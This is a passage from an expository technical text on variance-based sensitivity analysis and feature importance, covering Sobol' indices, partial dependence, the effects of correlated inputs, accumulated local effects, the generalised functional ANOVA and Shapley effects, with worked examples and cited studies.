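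The total index of an input is one minus the closed index of all the others, so estimating it from stored data requires rows that nearly match on every other input, and such rows are rare. Suppose a model has 20 independent inputs, each spread evenly over its range, and the table has 1,000 rows. A box around a point would have to cover about 70% of the range of each of the other 19 inputs to contain one row on average.

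Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for groups of one or two inputs, but guarantee only about $n^{-1/k}$ for groups of k inputs when k is three or more. Halving the error takes four times as many rows at the faster rate, while halving the guaranteed error for a group of 19 inputs takes about 524,000 times as many. In *New estimation of Sobol' indices using kernels*, da Veiga, Gamboa and colleagues (2023) limit the faster rate to groups of at most three inputs, which excludes total indices for models with five or more inputs. Their own estimator weights pairs of rows by distance, with some negative weights to cancel the bias. It reaches the faster rate for groups of any size, but only if the function is smooth enough, which for a group of 19 inputs would require almost ten derivatives.

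Nearest neighbours can also give total indices, by a method from *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects* (2018). For each row, the analyst finds the rows closest to it on every input except $X_i$ and computes the variance of their outputs. The analyst then averages these variances over the table. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) explains that the estimate converges as the table grows because the neighbours become arbitrarily close on the other inputs. In a table of ordinary size, the neighbours still differ on those inputs, which adds to the variance. An input that the model ignores can then get a clearly positive total index, whereas Jansen's estimator would give exactly zero.

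Analysts use the method when they have no alternative. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) applies it to radiation doses from medical scans, where only one sample of records was available and the distribution of the inputs was unknown. The study turns each category into a separate column of zeros and ones and puts the columns on a common scale so that distances between rows are meaningful. This scaling affects which rows count as neighbours, and therefore the indices.

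### The variance of a partial dependence curve

Machine learning analysts usually have both a model to query and a table of data, and the partial dependence curve uses both. To compute the curve for age, the analyst sets age to 20 in every row, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other ages traces out the curve.

*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) proposes measuring an input's importance by the standard deviation of its partial dependence curve, since a flat curve suggests that the input has little influence. If the inputs are independent, the curve is the average prediction conditional on that input, so its variance divided by the variance of the predictions is the first-order index.

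The method reuses the same rows at every point of the curve, so random variation from the separate effects of other inputs shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its variance. Only interactions add noise to that variance, so the bias is much smaller than in ordinary nested simulation.

Greenwell and colleagues tested the measure on a network trained on 500 examples with ten inputs, only five of which affected the outcome. The measure ranked those five highest. Two older scores, computed from the network's weights, each ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one.

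The scores that Greenwell and colleagues use are standard deviations, so they do not translate directly into shares of variance. In the model $1 + 3X_1 - 5X_2$, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score of $X_2$ is 1.67 times that of $X_1$, but its share of the variance is 2.78 times as large. For categories, they use a quarter of the curve's range in place of the standard deviation. With two equally common categories, the true standard deviation is half the range, so this rule halves the score.

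Each point on the curve also needs to be weighted by how often its input value occurs. In the version of the hospital example where one admission in fifty is an emergency, the average prediction is 3 days for planned admissions and 9 for emergencies. The variance of these averages is 0.71 with the correct weights, but 9 if both are counted equally.

Like any first-order measure, the curve's variance misses inputs that act only through interactions. *Partial Dependence Variance*, from the documentation of Alibi, a software library for explaining models, lists this as a drawback. Greenwell and colleagues also propose an interaction score, which measures how much one input's importance changes with the value of another. Alibi's documentation gives an example where this score also fails. The output is 1 if two inputs between −1 and 1 have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. Each input's importance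 is the same at every value of the other, so the score is zero, even though the output depends only on their interaction and both total indices are 1.

### A consistency result and its tests

Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, uses the curve's variance to study the relationship behind the data. Vannucci treats the outcome as an unknown function of the inputs plus random noise, and uses a trained model in place of that function. The model is trained on one part of the data and the curve is computed on another, with its points placed at quantiles so that common values get more weight. The estimate is the curve's variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions.

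Vannucci proves that this estimate converges to the first-order index of the unknown function as the training data, test data and number of points on the curve all grow. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent and that the trained model converges to the unknown function. Its only condition on the points is that they fill the input's range, but they must follow the input's distribution, as quantiles do, for the variance to be correct.

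The index measures an input's share of the variance in the predictable part of the outcome. If that part accounts for 30% of the outcome's variance, an input with an index of 0.5 accounts for 15%.

Vannucci tested the method on functions with known indices, using 1,000 training examples, 1,000 test examples and 500 repetitions. The average estimates for the Ishigami function were as follows.

| Input | Exact index | Neural network | Random forest | Boosted trees |
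|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.432 | 0.335 |
| $X_2$ | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.380 | 0.426 |
| $X_3$ | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The neural network and the boosted trees (a sequence of trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) came close. The random forest reversed the order of the two important inputs, although Vannucci writes that all three model types recovered the ranking. The estimates varied by only about 0.02 between repetitions, so chance does not explain the reversal. More training data reduced the errors of all three, but the forest's estimates remained somewhat biased. Using 100 points on the curve instead of 50 also helped, but using 150 made little further difference.

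When inputs are dependent, the estimate can exceed 1, so it may not be a share of the variance. In one test, the outcome depended directly on only one input, which was partly determined by six others. That input's average estimate was 1.09 with neural networks and 1.05 with boosted trees.

### Three sources of error

An estimated index can be wrong because the analyst made too few queries, there is too little data, or the fitted model differs from the true relationship.

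Using too few queries leaves random error in the estimate. With pick-freeze, quadrupling the number of rows halves this error, and running a trained model on the extra rows usually takes little compute.

More model queries cannot make up for too little data, because the stored rows stand in for the whole population. A lender with records of 500 applicants can query its model millions of times with their incomes and ages and still not know how incomes are distributed among other applicants. If the analyst cannot query the model, the number of rows also limits how well any estimator can separate one input's effect from the rest.

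An analyst can estimate the indices of a poorly fitted model precisely without learning those of the true relationship. This error matters only when the conclusion is about the world, or about a slow simulator that the fitted model replaces. Vannucci predicted the blood pressure of 4,178 people in a US health survey from eight inputs. The estimated share for age was 0.64 with a random forest, 0.57 with a neural network and 0.40 with boosted trees. All three figures could be right for their own models, but at least two must be wrong as estimates of how much of the predictable variation in blood pressure is associated with age.

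### Confidence intervals

Analysts often bootstrap pick-freeze estimates to get confidence intervals. They draw N row numbers at random with replacement, take those rows from A, B and all the hybrid tables, and recompute the indices. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times shows how much the estimates vary, without new model queries.

Mohammadi and colleagues did this in two R packages for the function $3X_1^2 + X_2X_3 - 2X_4$, with N = 5,000 and inputs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both packages estimated the first-order index of $X_2$ at 0.018, which is correct, although the paper's table of exact values lists it as zero. The 95% interval was 0.011 to 0.024 from *sensobol* and −0.007 to 0.047 from the other package. For $X_1$, whose index is 0.677, *sensobol* had the wider interval, 0.645 to 0.709, compared with 0.664 to 0.690 from the other package. The packages used the same A and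 B but different first-order estimators, and neither estimator was more precise for both inputs.

Bootstrapping works less well for rank and nearest-neighbour estimators, because a row drawn twice becomes its own neighbour, with an identical output, and this inflates the first-order index. For rank estimators, Gamboa and colleagues derive a formula for the estimate's variance, which gives a confidence interval without resampling. Chatterjee and colleagues provide a test of whether a group's closed index is zero. The test remains valid for large groups because the bias of their estimator disappears when the true index is zero.

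A bootstrap of the queries measures only the error from using a limited number of them. To include variation in the data, an analyst must resample the data and retrain the model. Vannucci repeated the blood pressure analysis on 100 random splits into training and test data, and the share for age had a standard deviation of about 0.03 for each type of model. The splits reuse many of the same people, so this probably understates how much the share would change in a new survey. The standard deviation is also much smaller than the 0.23 gap between the random forest and the boosted trees, which an interval computed from one type of model would not show.

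## What correlated inputs do to the indices

In most real datasets the inputs depend on one another: older applicants tend to earn more, and larger houses tend to have more bathrooms. An analyst can still compute the first-order and total indices from their definitions, but an input's first-order index can then exceed its total index, which is impossible when the inputs are independent.

### Two correlated inputs

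If the two inputs of the model $Y = X_1 + X_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, the variance of the output is 1 + 1 + 2r, or 2(1 + r).

Someone who knows $X_1$ also knows something about $X_2$, whose best guess is $rX_1$. The best guess of the output is therefore $(1 + r)X_1$, and

$$S_1 = \frac{(1+r)^2}{2(1+r)} = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

For the total index, suppose that someone knows $X_2$. The remaining uncertainty about $X_1$ has a variance of $1 - r^2$, so

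$$T_1 = \frac{1-r^2}{2(1+r)} = \frac{1-r}{2}.$$

The indices of $X_2$ are the same by symmetry.

| Correlation | Variance of output | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

These are special cases of formulas for any coefficients and variances, given in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017).

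At a correlation of 0.9 the total index is smaller than the first-order index, which is impossible with independent inputs. To see why, write $X_2$ as $rX_1 + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,U$, where U is a standard normal variable independent of $X_1$. The model becomes

$$Y = (1+r)X_1 + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,U,$$

or about $1.9X_1 + 0.44U$. These two terms are independent, and they account for 95% and 5% of the variance. U is the part of $X_2$ that $X_1$ cannot predict, so its 5% is the total index of $X_2$. The first-order index of an input includes all the variation it has in common with the other input, and the total index includes none of it. The word "total" comes from the independent case, where the index adds up every piece of the function that involves the input.

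Both numbers still have a sensible interpretation. If a bank can collect only one of these two facts about an applicant, either one will explain 95% of the variation in the score. If it already has one, the other explains only the remaining 5%.

The sums and differences of the indices, however, no longer measure interaction. The model above has no interactions, yet its first-order indices add up to 1.9 when r is 0.9 and to 0.1 when r is −0.9. In the second case, reading the shortfall from 1 as interaction would wrongly attribute 90% of the variance to it. An interaction can also go undetected. Iooss and Prieur study $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ are correlated and $X_2$ is independent of both. With unit variances and a correlation of 0.7, $X_3$ has a first-order index of 0.245 and a total index of 0.255. These differ by only 0.01, although the model uses $X_3$ only in an interaction.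 The first-order index comes entirely from the correlation with $X_1$.

The simplest example of the same effect is the model $Y = X_1$ with a proxy input $X_2$ that has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. The unused input $X_2$ has a first-order index of 0.81 and a total index of 0, while $X_1$ has a total index of only 0.19.

When inputs are correlated, a total index of zero still means that the other inputs determine the output for cases that follow the input distribution, but the model may still use the input. If the two inputs in $Y = X_1 + X_2$ were perfectly correlated, both total indices would be zero. An analyst could then drop either input, but dropping both would remove all the information about $Y$.

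### Independent and conditional replacement

Jansen's estimator of the total index replaces one input with a new value and measures how much the output changes. When inputs are dependent, the analyst has to choose which distribution to draw the new value from. Independent replacement uses the input's overall distribution, regardless of the other inputs, while conditional replacement uses its distribution among cases where the other inputs have the same values.

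In the two-input example, half the average squared change in the output is 1 under independent replacement, whatever the correlation. Under conditional replacement it is $1 - r^2$, or 0.19 when r is 0.9. Dividing 0.19 by the output's variance of 3.8 gives the total index, 0.05. Under independent replacement, dividing 1 by the output's variance gives 0.26 when r is 0.9 and 5 when r is −0.9, so this version is not a share of the variance. However, it is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the input, as Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The total index loses this property.

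Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, describe independent replacement as true to the model but not to the data, and conditional replacement as the reverse. They also point out that the scores depend on which inputs the analyst redraws. The total index requires redrawing one input given all the others, which gives low scores to inputs that the model relies on heavily if other inputs carry the same information. The first-order index requires redrawing all the others given one input, which gives positive scores to inputs that the model never uses.

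An input the model uses can score so low that it ranks below one with less effect on the output. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider a model that adds three inputs, the first two strongly correlated. If the model is $X_1 + X_2 + 0.2X_3$ and the correlation is 0.99, the numerator of the total index is 0.02 for $X_1$ and 0.04 for $X_3$. $X_3$ therefore ranks first, although a one-unit change in $X_1$ changes the output five times as much.

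Whether that ranking is wrong depends on whether the correlation will persist. Zhu and Apley are most concerned about cases where someone may later control the inputs separately. If a factory's temperature and pressure always rose together in the training data but an engineer can now set them independently, the engineer needs to know how the model responds to each. For someone deciding which measurements to keep buying while the correlation persists, the low total indices are the useful ones.

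Independent replacement creates cases that could never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status across patients makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

### How models behave outside their data

Such a case would do little harm if the model gave a sensible answer for it. Hooker and Mentch, who revised their paper with a third author, S. Zhou, in 2021, tested what flexible models do instead. They simulated an outcome from ten inputs:

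$$X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4 + X_5 + 0X_6 + 0.5X_7 + 0.8X_8 + 1.2X_9 + 1.5X_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 examples, with each input uniform between 0 and 1. The inputs were independent except for $X_1$ and $X_2$, which were linked by a Gaussian copula, which gives inputs of any distribution the kind of dependence that correlated normal variables have. They repeated this 50 times and ranked the inputs by permutation importance (the rise in a model's error after shuffling one input's values). Borgonovo and colleagues show that if the model predicts perfectly, the rise in squared error is exactly twice the numerator of the total index with independent replacement.

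When all the inputs were independent, the three models gave the same ranking, which matched the order of the coefficients. With a correlation parameter of 0.9, the linear regression still gave the correct order. The forest and the network ranked $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $X_9$, whose coefficient is larger.

More data helped only when the correlation was weak. In a second version, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.8, which should give these two inputs an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. With strong correlation, the inputs' average rank fell as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 examples, but never below 5.

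A smaller simulation explains the error. The outcome was $X_1$ plus a little noise, $X_2$ was irrelevant, and the two inputs again had a correlation parameter of 0.9. The 200 training points lay along the diagonal of a square, which left two corners almost empty. Along the diagonal, the forest had learned to predict from $X_1$ alone. In the almost empty corners, each tree used an average from one of the two neighboring populated corners, depending on where its splits fell. Changing $X_2$ alone moved a point from the diagonal into one of the almost empty corners and so changed the prediction.

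The forest's predictions do change with $X_2$ in those corners, so the positive score accurately describes the function. But the score is no use for understanding the relationship the forest learned or its predictions for realistic cases.

Borgonovo and colleagues also repeated the ten-input test with conditional replacement. They calculated the correct values from the true formula, as twice the numerator of the total index. For $X_1$ and $X_2$, the correct value fell from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 with it. This is below the value of about 0.042 for $X_7$, even though the coefficient of $X_7$ is half as large. Under conditional replacement, the linear regression and the neural network came close to the correct values, while the forest's estimates varied more.

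Under independent replacement, the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ rose for the forest but stayed near 0.167 for the linear regression and the network. In Hooker and Mentch's study, the network's scores for these inputs were too high. The two studies trained their networks with different software, and such details can affect a network's predictions outside its training data.

The two papers also use different standards of correctness. Hooker and Mentch compare the scores with the coefficients, which imply that $X_1$ should tie with $X_3$. Borgonovo and colleagues compare them with the conditional total index, which implies that $X_1$ should rank below $X_7$. A method can therefore fail one of these standards even if its calculations are numerically correct and it meets the other.

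Extrapolation can be much worse on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to 506 records of house values around Boston, and it explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. Under independent replacement, the most important input was the proportion of land zoned for large lots, with a score of about 220, even though the variance of the house values was only 84. Under conditional replacement, the score dropped to 0.72. A random forest's scores changed far less, perhaps because a forest only averages outcomes from its training data, whereas a product of two inputs keeps growing outside the data.

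Conditional replacement requires knowing each input's distribution given all the others, which is difficult with many continuous inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues convert every input to a normal scale by the rank of its values, predict one input from the rest, shuffle the prediction errors across the data, and convert the results back. This reproduces the input distribution if the dependence between inputs follows a Gaussian copula. On the housing regression, Gaussian knockoffs, a second method with the same guarantee, only reduced the score from 220 to 54.

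Another approach is to shuffle an input only among rows with similar values of the inputs correlated with it. Zhu and Apley note that if there are many of those inputs, each group of rows has to span a wide range of their values to contain enough rows, and shuffling within it again creates unrealistic cases.

### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley want a score that depends on how the model responds to an input, like the scores from independent replacement, but that doesn't require querying the model far from its data. They build on accumulated local effects (ALE), a type of curve they introduced in 2020 as an alternative to partial dependence.

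To draw the curve for age, an analyst divides the rows into slices of neighbouring ages, with about the same number of rows in each. For every row in the slice from 40 to 45, the analyst computes the model's output with age set to 45 and with age set to 40, leaving the other inputs alone, and takes the difference. The average difference is the local effect in that slice. Adding up the local effects from the youngest slice onwards gives the curve:

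$$\hat g_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{slice } k} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big].$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the edges of slice k, $n_k$ is the number of rows in it, $x_{i,-j}$ is row i's inputs other than input j, and k(x) is the slice that contains x. The method moves each row only as far as the edges of its own slice, so it never changes the age of a 42-year-old with a mortgage to 10.

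The variance of this curve over the data measures the input's importance, excluding interactions. For $Y = X_1 + X_2$, every local effect equals the width of its slice, so the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1 and a variance of 1 at any correlation $r$. Independent replacement gives the same variance, but this method gets it without evaluating the model away from the data. The average output given $X_1$ instead has a slope of $1 + r$. An input that the model does not use has local effects of exactly zero.

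The curve needs two queries per row for each input, or 40,000 for ten inputs and 2,000 rows.

Averaging local effects within slices can cancel out interactions, as averaging does in partial dependence. Zhu and Apley therefore add a total-effect version, path ALE. It accumulates individual local effects along many paths through the data, without averaging them first. Each input gets a collection of curves, and its importance is the variance over both the curves and the input's values.

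On simulated and real data, path ALE ranked the inputs much as permutation importance and Shapley-based scores did when the fitted model extrapolated well, and it took a fraction of the computing time. When the model extrapolated poorly, path ALE agreed more reliably than the other methods with reasonable definitions of the true importance. It also varied less between repetitions when the training sample was small.

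ALE scores do not add up to the output's variance, and Zhu and Apley defend this. When r is close to −1 in the two-input example, the inputs nearly cancel and the output hardly varies. Scores that divided up this variance would be close to zero for both inputs, even though changing either input by one unit still changes the output by one unit. That is a good reason to prefer ALE for describing the function, but an analyst who wants to know where the observed variation comes from needs another measure.

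Correlation also affects ALE when inputs interact. If a model multiplies two standard normal inputs with correlation r, each input's partial dependence curve is flat, but its ALE curve is $rx^2/2$ plus a constant. When r is positive, the two inputs usually have the same sign, so raising $X_1$ tends to raise the output if $X_1$ is positive and lower it if $X_1$ is negative. Molnar and colleagues mention criticism that ALE plots can be unintuitive even for simple linear models with interactions.

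Some scores based on ALE lack its advantages. Borgonovo and colleagues tried averaging the squared differences across individual slices without accumulating them. In a model with a slope of 1 and K equal slices between 0 and 1, this gives $1/(2K^2)$, so finer slices shrink the score towards zero. In the ten-input test, both its values and its ranking were far from the conditional total indices. A second score, which divides each difference by the slice's width, gave equal importance to all five inputs with a coefficient of 1, whether or not they were correlated. This doesn't match the conditional total indices either, but it agrees with Zhu and Apley's criteria.

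### The generalised functional ANOVA

Another way to deal with dependence is to change how the function is split into pieces. The usual method takes the average output given each group of inputs and subtracts the pieces for smaller groups. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) applies this method to a sum of two correlated normal inputs. For $Y = X_1 + X_2$ with r = 0.9, the one-input effects are $1.9X_1$ and $1.9X_2$. Because the pieces must add up to the model, the remaining $-0.9X_1 - 0.9X_2$ is counted as an interaction, even though the model has none. The variances of the three pieces add up to 10.3, while the variance of the output is 3.8.

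Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 developed a version for dependent inputs, the generalised functional ANOVA. It requires each piece to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its own inputs, rather than with every other piece. This condition is called hierarchical orthogonality. An interaction between age and income, for example, must contain nothing that age alone or income alone could predict, but the separate effects of age and income may be correlated. For $Y = X_1 + X_2$, the pieces $X_1$ and $X_2$ with no interaction satisfy this condition whatever the correlation between the inputs.

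In the hospital example, if the two age groups are equal in size and 80% of patients aged 65 or over are emergencies, compared with 20% of younger patients, the model's mean prediction becomes 6.6 days. Its prediction for any given patient stays the same.

| Patients | Share of patients | Prediction | Age effect | Admission effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, planned | 40% | 2 | −2 | −3 | +0.4 |
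| Under 65, emergency | 10% | 6 | −2 | +3 | −1.6 |
| 65 or over, planned | 10% | 4 | +2 | −3 | −1.6 |
| 65 or over, emergency | 40% | 12 | +2 | +3 | +0.4 |

The interaction averages to zero within each age group and each admission type when weighted by how common each combination is. The effects of age and admission are the same as when the inputs were independent, but their first-order indices rise to 69% and 85% because each input now also predicts the other.

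The output's variance is 20.84. The age effect has a variance of 4, the admission effect 9 and the interaction 0.64. The remaining 7.2 is twice the covariance between the age and admission effects. Assigning half of the 7.2 to each input gives shares of 36% for age, 60% for admission type and 3% for the interaction.

### Holes and negative shares

Owen and Prieur raise two objections to measuring importance this way. One is that the conditions for the decomposition to exist are too strict. The version they discuss requires the joint density of the inputs to be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if any group of inputs were independent of the rest. This rules out holes, which are combinations of input values that never occur even though each value occurs separately. For example, a dataset that includes applicants' ages and their years at their current address has a hole, because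 those years cannot exceed the applicant's age.

Correlated normal inputs fail the condition too, even though they have no holes. With a correlation of 0.9, $X_1 = 4$ together with $X_2 = -4$ is far rarer than it would be under independence. The ratio of the joint density to the independent one approaches zero further out in that direction, so no fixed fraction satisfies the condition.

Pick-freeze sampling also fails when the input distribution has holes, which are combinations of values that cannot occur. In Owen and Prieur's simplest case, two inputs take only the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). If an analyst freezes the first input at 1, the second can only be 0, so the analyst cannot pick a different value for it.

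Another objection is that an input's share can be negative. For example, if $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$ and the inputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.8, the output's variance is 1.8. The effect of $X_2$ has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −1.6 with the effect of $X_1$, so its share is (1 − 1.6)/1.8, or −33%, while $X_1$ gets 133%. An input that the model never used would get a share of zero and so rank above $X_2$.

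The number is negative because $X_2$ mostly offsets the variation from $X_1$, so deleting $X_2$ from the formula would raise the output's variance from 1.8 to 4. A negative value helps explain where the variance comes from, but it is useless for ranking inputs. Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley effects instead, which are never negative and can be defined even when some combinations of input values cannot occur.

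### Weaker conditions and explicit formulas

Later work has mostly answered the objection about existence. According to Ferrere and colleagues, Il Idrissi and co-authors (2025) showed that the decomposition also exists and is unique for inputs with an unbounded range, under mild conditions on the dependence. But proving that its terms exist does not provide a way to compute them.

In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit construction for continuous inputs. They write each piece as a weighted sum of known functions. Each function is a product of polynomials, one for every input in the group, divided by the group's joint density. Dividing by the density makes the method work when inputs are dependent, because averaging over the input distribution multiplies by the same density and cancels it. The polynomials then average to zero against any function of fewer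 inputs from the group, as hierarchical orthogonality requires.

This construction has stricter conditions than the existence results. Every input must lie in a bounded range, and the density must stay between two positive limits everywhere in the box formed by those ranges, so regions of zero density are still excluded. Normal inputs qualify only if the analyst cuts off their tails. The exact sum has infinitely many terms, so the analyst must choose how many to keep, as well as estimate the densities from the data and fit the weights by regression. Ferrere and colleagues do not derive a convergence rate for the resulting estimates.

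The input distribution can have holes if the inputs are categorical. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the polynomials with functions equal to 1, 0 or −1 divided by the probability of each combination of inputs. Similarly, the interaction in each row of the hospital table is plus or minus 0.16 divided by that row's share of patients.

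Finding the weights requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for every possible combination of categories. Ferrere and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 combinations, which allows thirteen yes-or-no inputs (8,192 combinations) but not fourteen (16,384). For larger problems, they use only the combinations that occur in the data and select as many functions as there are distinct rows, which is enough to reproduce the model's output on those rows exactly.

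Neither construction removes negative shares. The formulas make the pieces easier to compute, but the pieces can still be negatively correlated.

The categorical decomposition is unique only if every combination of input values can occur. When some cannot, the result depends on which functions the analyst selects. Ferrere and colleagues do not consider this a major problem in practice, because they prefer the simplest decomposition, the one with as few interactions as possible. But several decompositions can be equally simple. Suppose that two yes-or-no inputs always agree in the data, and that the model predicts 10 when both are yes and 0 when both are no. The whole effect could belong to either input or be split between them, with no difference in simplicity. Only a query in which the two inputs disagree could show which one the model uses, and such a query lies outside the data.

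## Shapley effects: dividing all the variance among the inputs

First-order and total indices don't generally add up to 100%, and the shares from the generalised functional ANOVA can be negative. Shapley effects avoid both problems. Art Owen proposed them in 2014 for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum named them in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016) and recommended them for dependent inputs as well.

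### A game between inputs

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley wanted a rule for dividing what a team earns among its members. In Owen's version, the members are the inputs, and a group's earnings are its closed index, the share of variance explained by knowing every input in the group. This share is 0 when no inputs are known and 1 when all of them are.

Suppose someone learns the inputs of the hospital model one at a time, with age and admission type independent. The variance of the predictions is 14. If they learn age first, it explains 4, and admission type then explains the other 10. In the opposite order, admission type explains 9 and age explains the other 5. An input's Shapley effect is the additional variance it explains, averaged over all orders, so age gets 4.5 out of 14, or 32%, and admission type gets 9.5, or 68%.

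For d inputs, the average is

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{u \subseteq -i} \binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\big(S^{\mathrm{cl}}_{u\cup\{i\}} - S^{\mathrm{cl}}_u\big),$$

where u runs over every group that does not contain $X_i$. In a random order, $X_i$ is equally likely to come first, second or in any later place, and every group of the right size is equally likely to come before it. The weights in the formula are these probabilities.

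Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the value of the whole team (efficiency).
- Two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares (symmetry).
- A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing (dummy).
- If two games with the same players are merged by adding their values, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games (additivity).

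Additivity applies, for example, when a model has two outputs and the analyst divides the sum of their variances among the inputs. It does not apply when two models are added together, because the variance of the sum also depends on the covariance between them.

Owen and Prieur find these conditions very compelling. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) doubt that conditions meant for members of a team suit the inputs of a statistical model. Most groups of inputs predict poorly, and Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason why the gain from adding an input to such a group should affect its importance. They also question whether importance should add up when inputs interact.

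### Equal shares of each interaction

When the inputs are independent, Owen's result is that each piece of the functional ANOVA is divided equally among the inputs it involves:

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}\sum_{u \ni i} \frac{V_u}{|u|}.$$

This is because an interaction adds to the explained variance only once all its inputs are known, and in a random order each of those inputs is equally likely to come last.

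In the earlier model $Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + X_2X_3$, the interaction accounts for 1/6 of the variance, so $X_2$ and $X_3$ each get 1/12 from it.

| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| $X_2$ | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Sum | 0.833 | 1 | 1.167 |

With independent inputs, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total indices because it includes only part of each interaction. Here it is exactly halfway. Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020), in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, show that this happens whenever an input takes part only in two-input interactions, and that larger interactions put the effect below the midpoint.

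The choice of index can change the ranking of the inputs. For the Ishigami function, $X_2$ has the largest first-order index, 0.442 compared with 0.314 for $X_1$. But $X_1$ has the largest total index, 0.558, because it interacts with $X_3$. The Shapley effects of the two inputs are almost equal, 0.442 for $X_2$ and 0.436 for $X_1$.

A Shapley effect doesn't show how much of an input's share of the variance comes from interactions. Iooss and Prieur therefore consider it unsuitable for deciding which uncertain input to measure first, though they recommend it for screening. When inputs are independent, the first-order index can be used directly to decide which to measure first.

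### Why correlation does not break the division

Shapley effects add up to 1 even when inputs are correlated. As the inputs are learned one at a time, in any order, the explained share of the variance rises from 0 to 1. The gains therefore add up to 1 in every order, and so do their averages across orders. The effects also cannot be negative, because learning another input never reduces the explained variance, since anyone predicting the output could ignore it. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) lists this as an advantage over Sobol' indices.

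In the earlier example of $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$ with a correlation of −0.8, the generalised functional ANOVA gave $X_1$ 133% of the variance and $X_2$ −33%, whereas the Shapley effects are 80% and 20%. For $Y = X_1 + X_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, whichever input comes first explains 95% and the other adds 5%, so each gets 50%. The Shapley effects would be the same at any other correlation, so we cannot tell from them how much information the two inputs share.

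With two inputs, the Shapley effect is always the midpoint of the first-order and total indices, even under correlation, but with three it can lie outside the range between them. In Iooss and Prieur's model $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.7, $X_3$ has a first-order index of 0.245, a total index of 0.255 and a Shapley effect of 0.291. The effect is larger because $X_3$ explains an additional 0.745 of the variance when it is added after $X_2$ but before $X_1$, since it then both completes the interaction term $X_2X_3$ and helps predict $X_1$. The first-order and total indices miss this contribution because they only cover the cases where $X_3$ is added first or last.

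Shapley effects are still defined when some combinations of inputs cannot occur. Owen and Prieur give the example of predicting a sea turtle's weight from whether it is male and whether it is bearing eggs. No turtle is both, but the average weight given the observed value of either input, or of both, is still defined. If males and egg-bearing females differed from the remaining turtles by the same weight, the input for the more common group would have the larger effect.

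Iooss and Prieur also tested Shapley effects as a screening tool on a simulation of ultrasonic weld inspection. The simulation had 11 inputs: four elastic coefficients and the orientations of the metal grains in seven regions, many of them correlated. Three of the coefficients had effects below 3% each, about 6% in total. Fixing all three at their means lowered the output's variance by 5.3%, close to that total. But these three were independent of all the other inputs, so the test did not cover fixing correlated inputs.

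### LMG and Johnson indices in linear regression

Statisticians used the same averaging for linear regression long before Owen's proposal. Richard Lindeman, Peter Merenda and Ruth Gold described the LMG measure in a 1980 textbook. It divides a regression's R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, among its inputs. The value of a group of inputs is the R² of a regression on that group alone.

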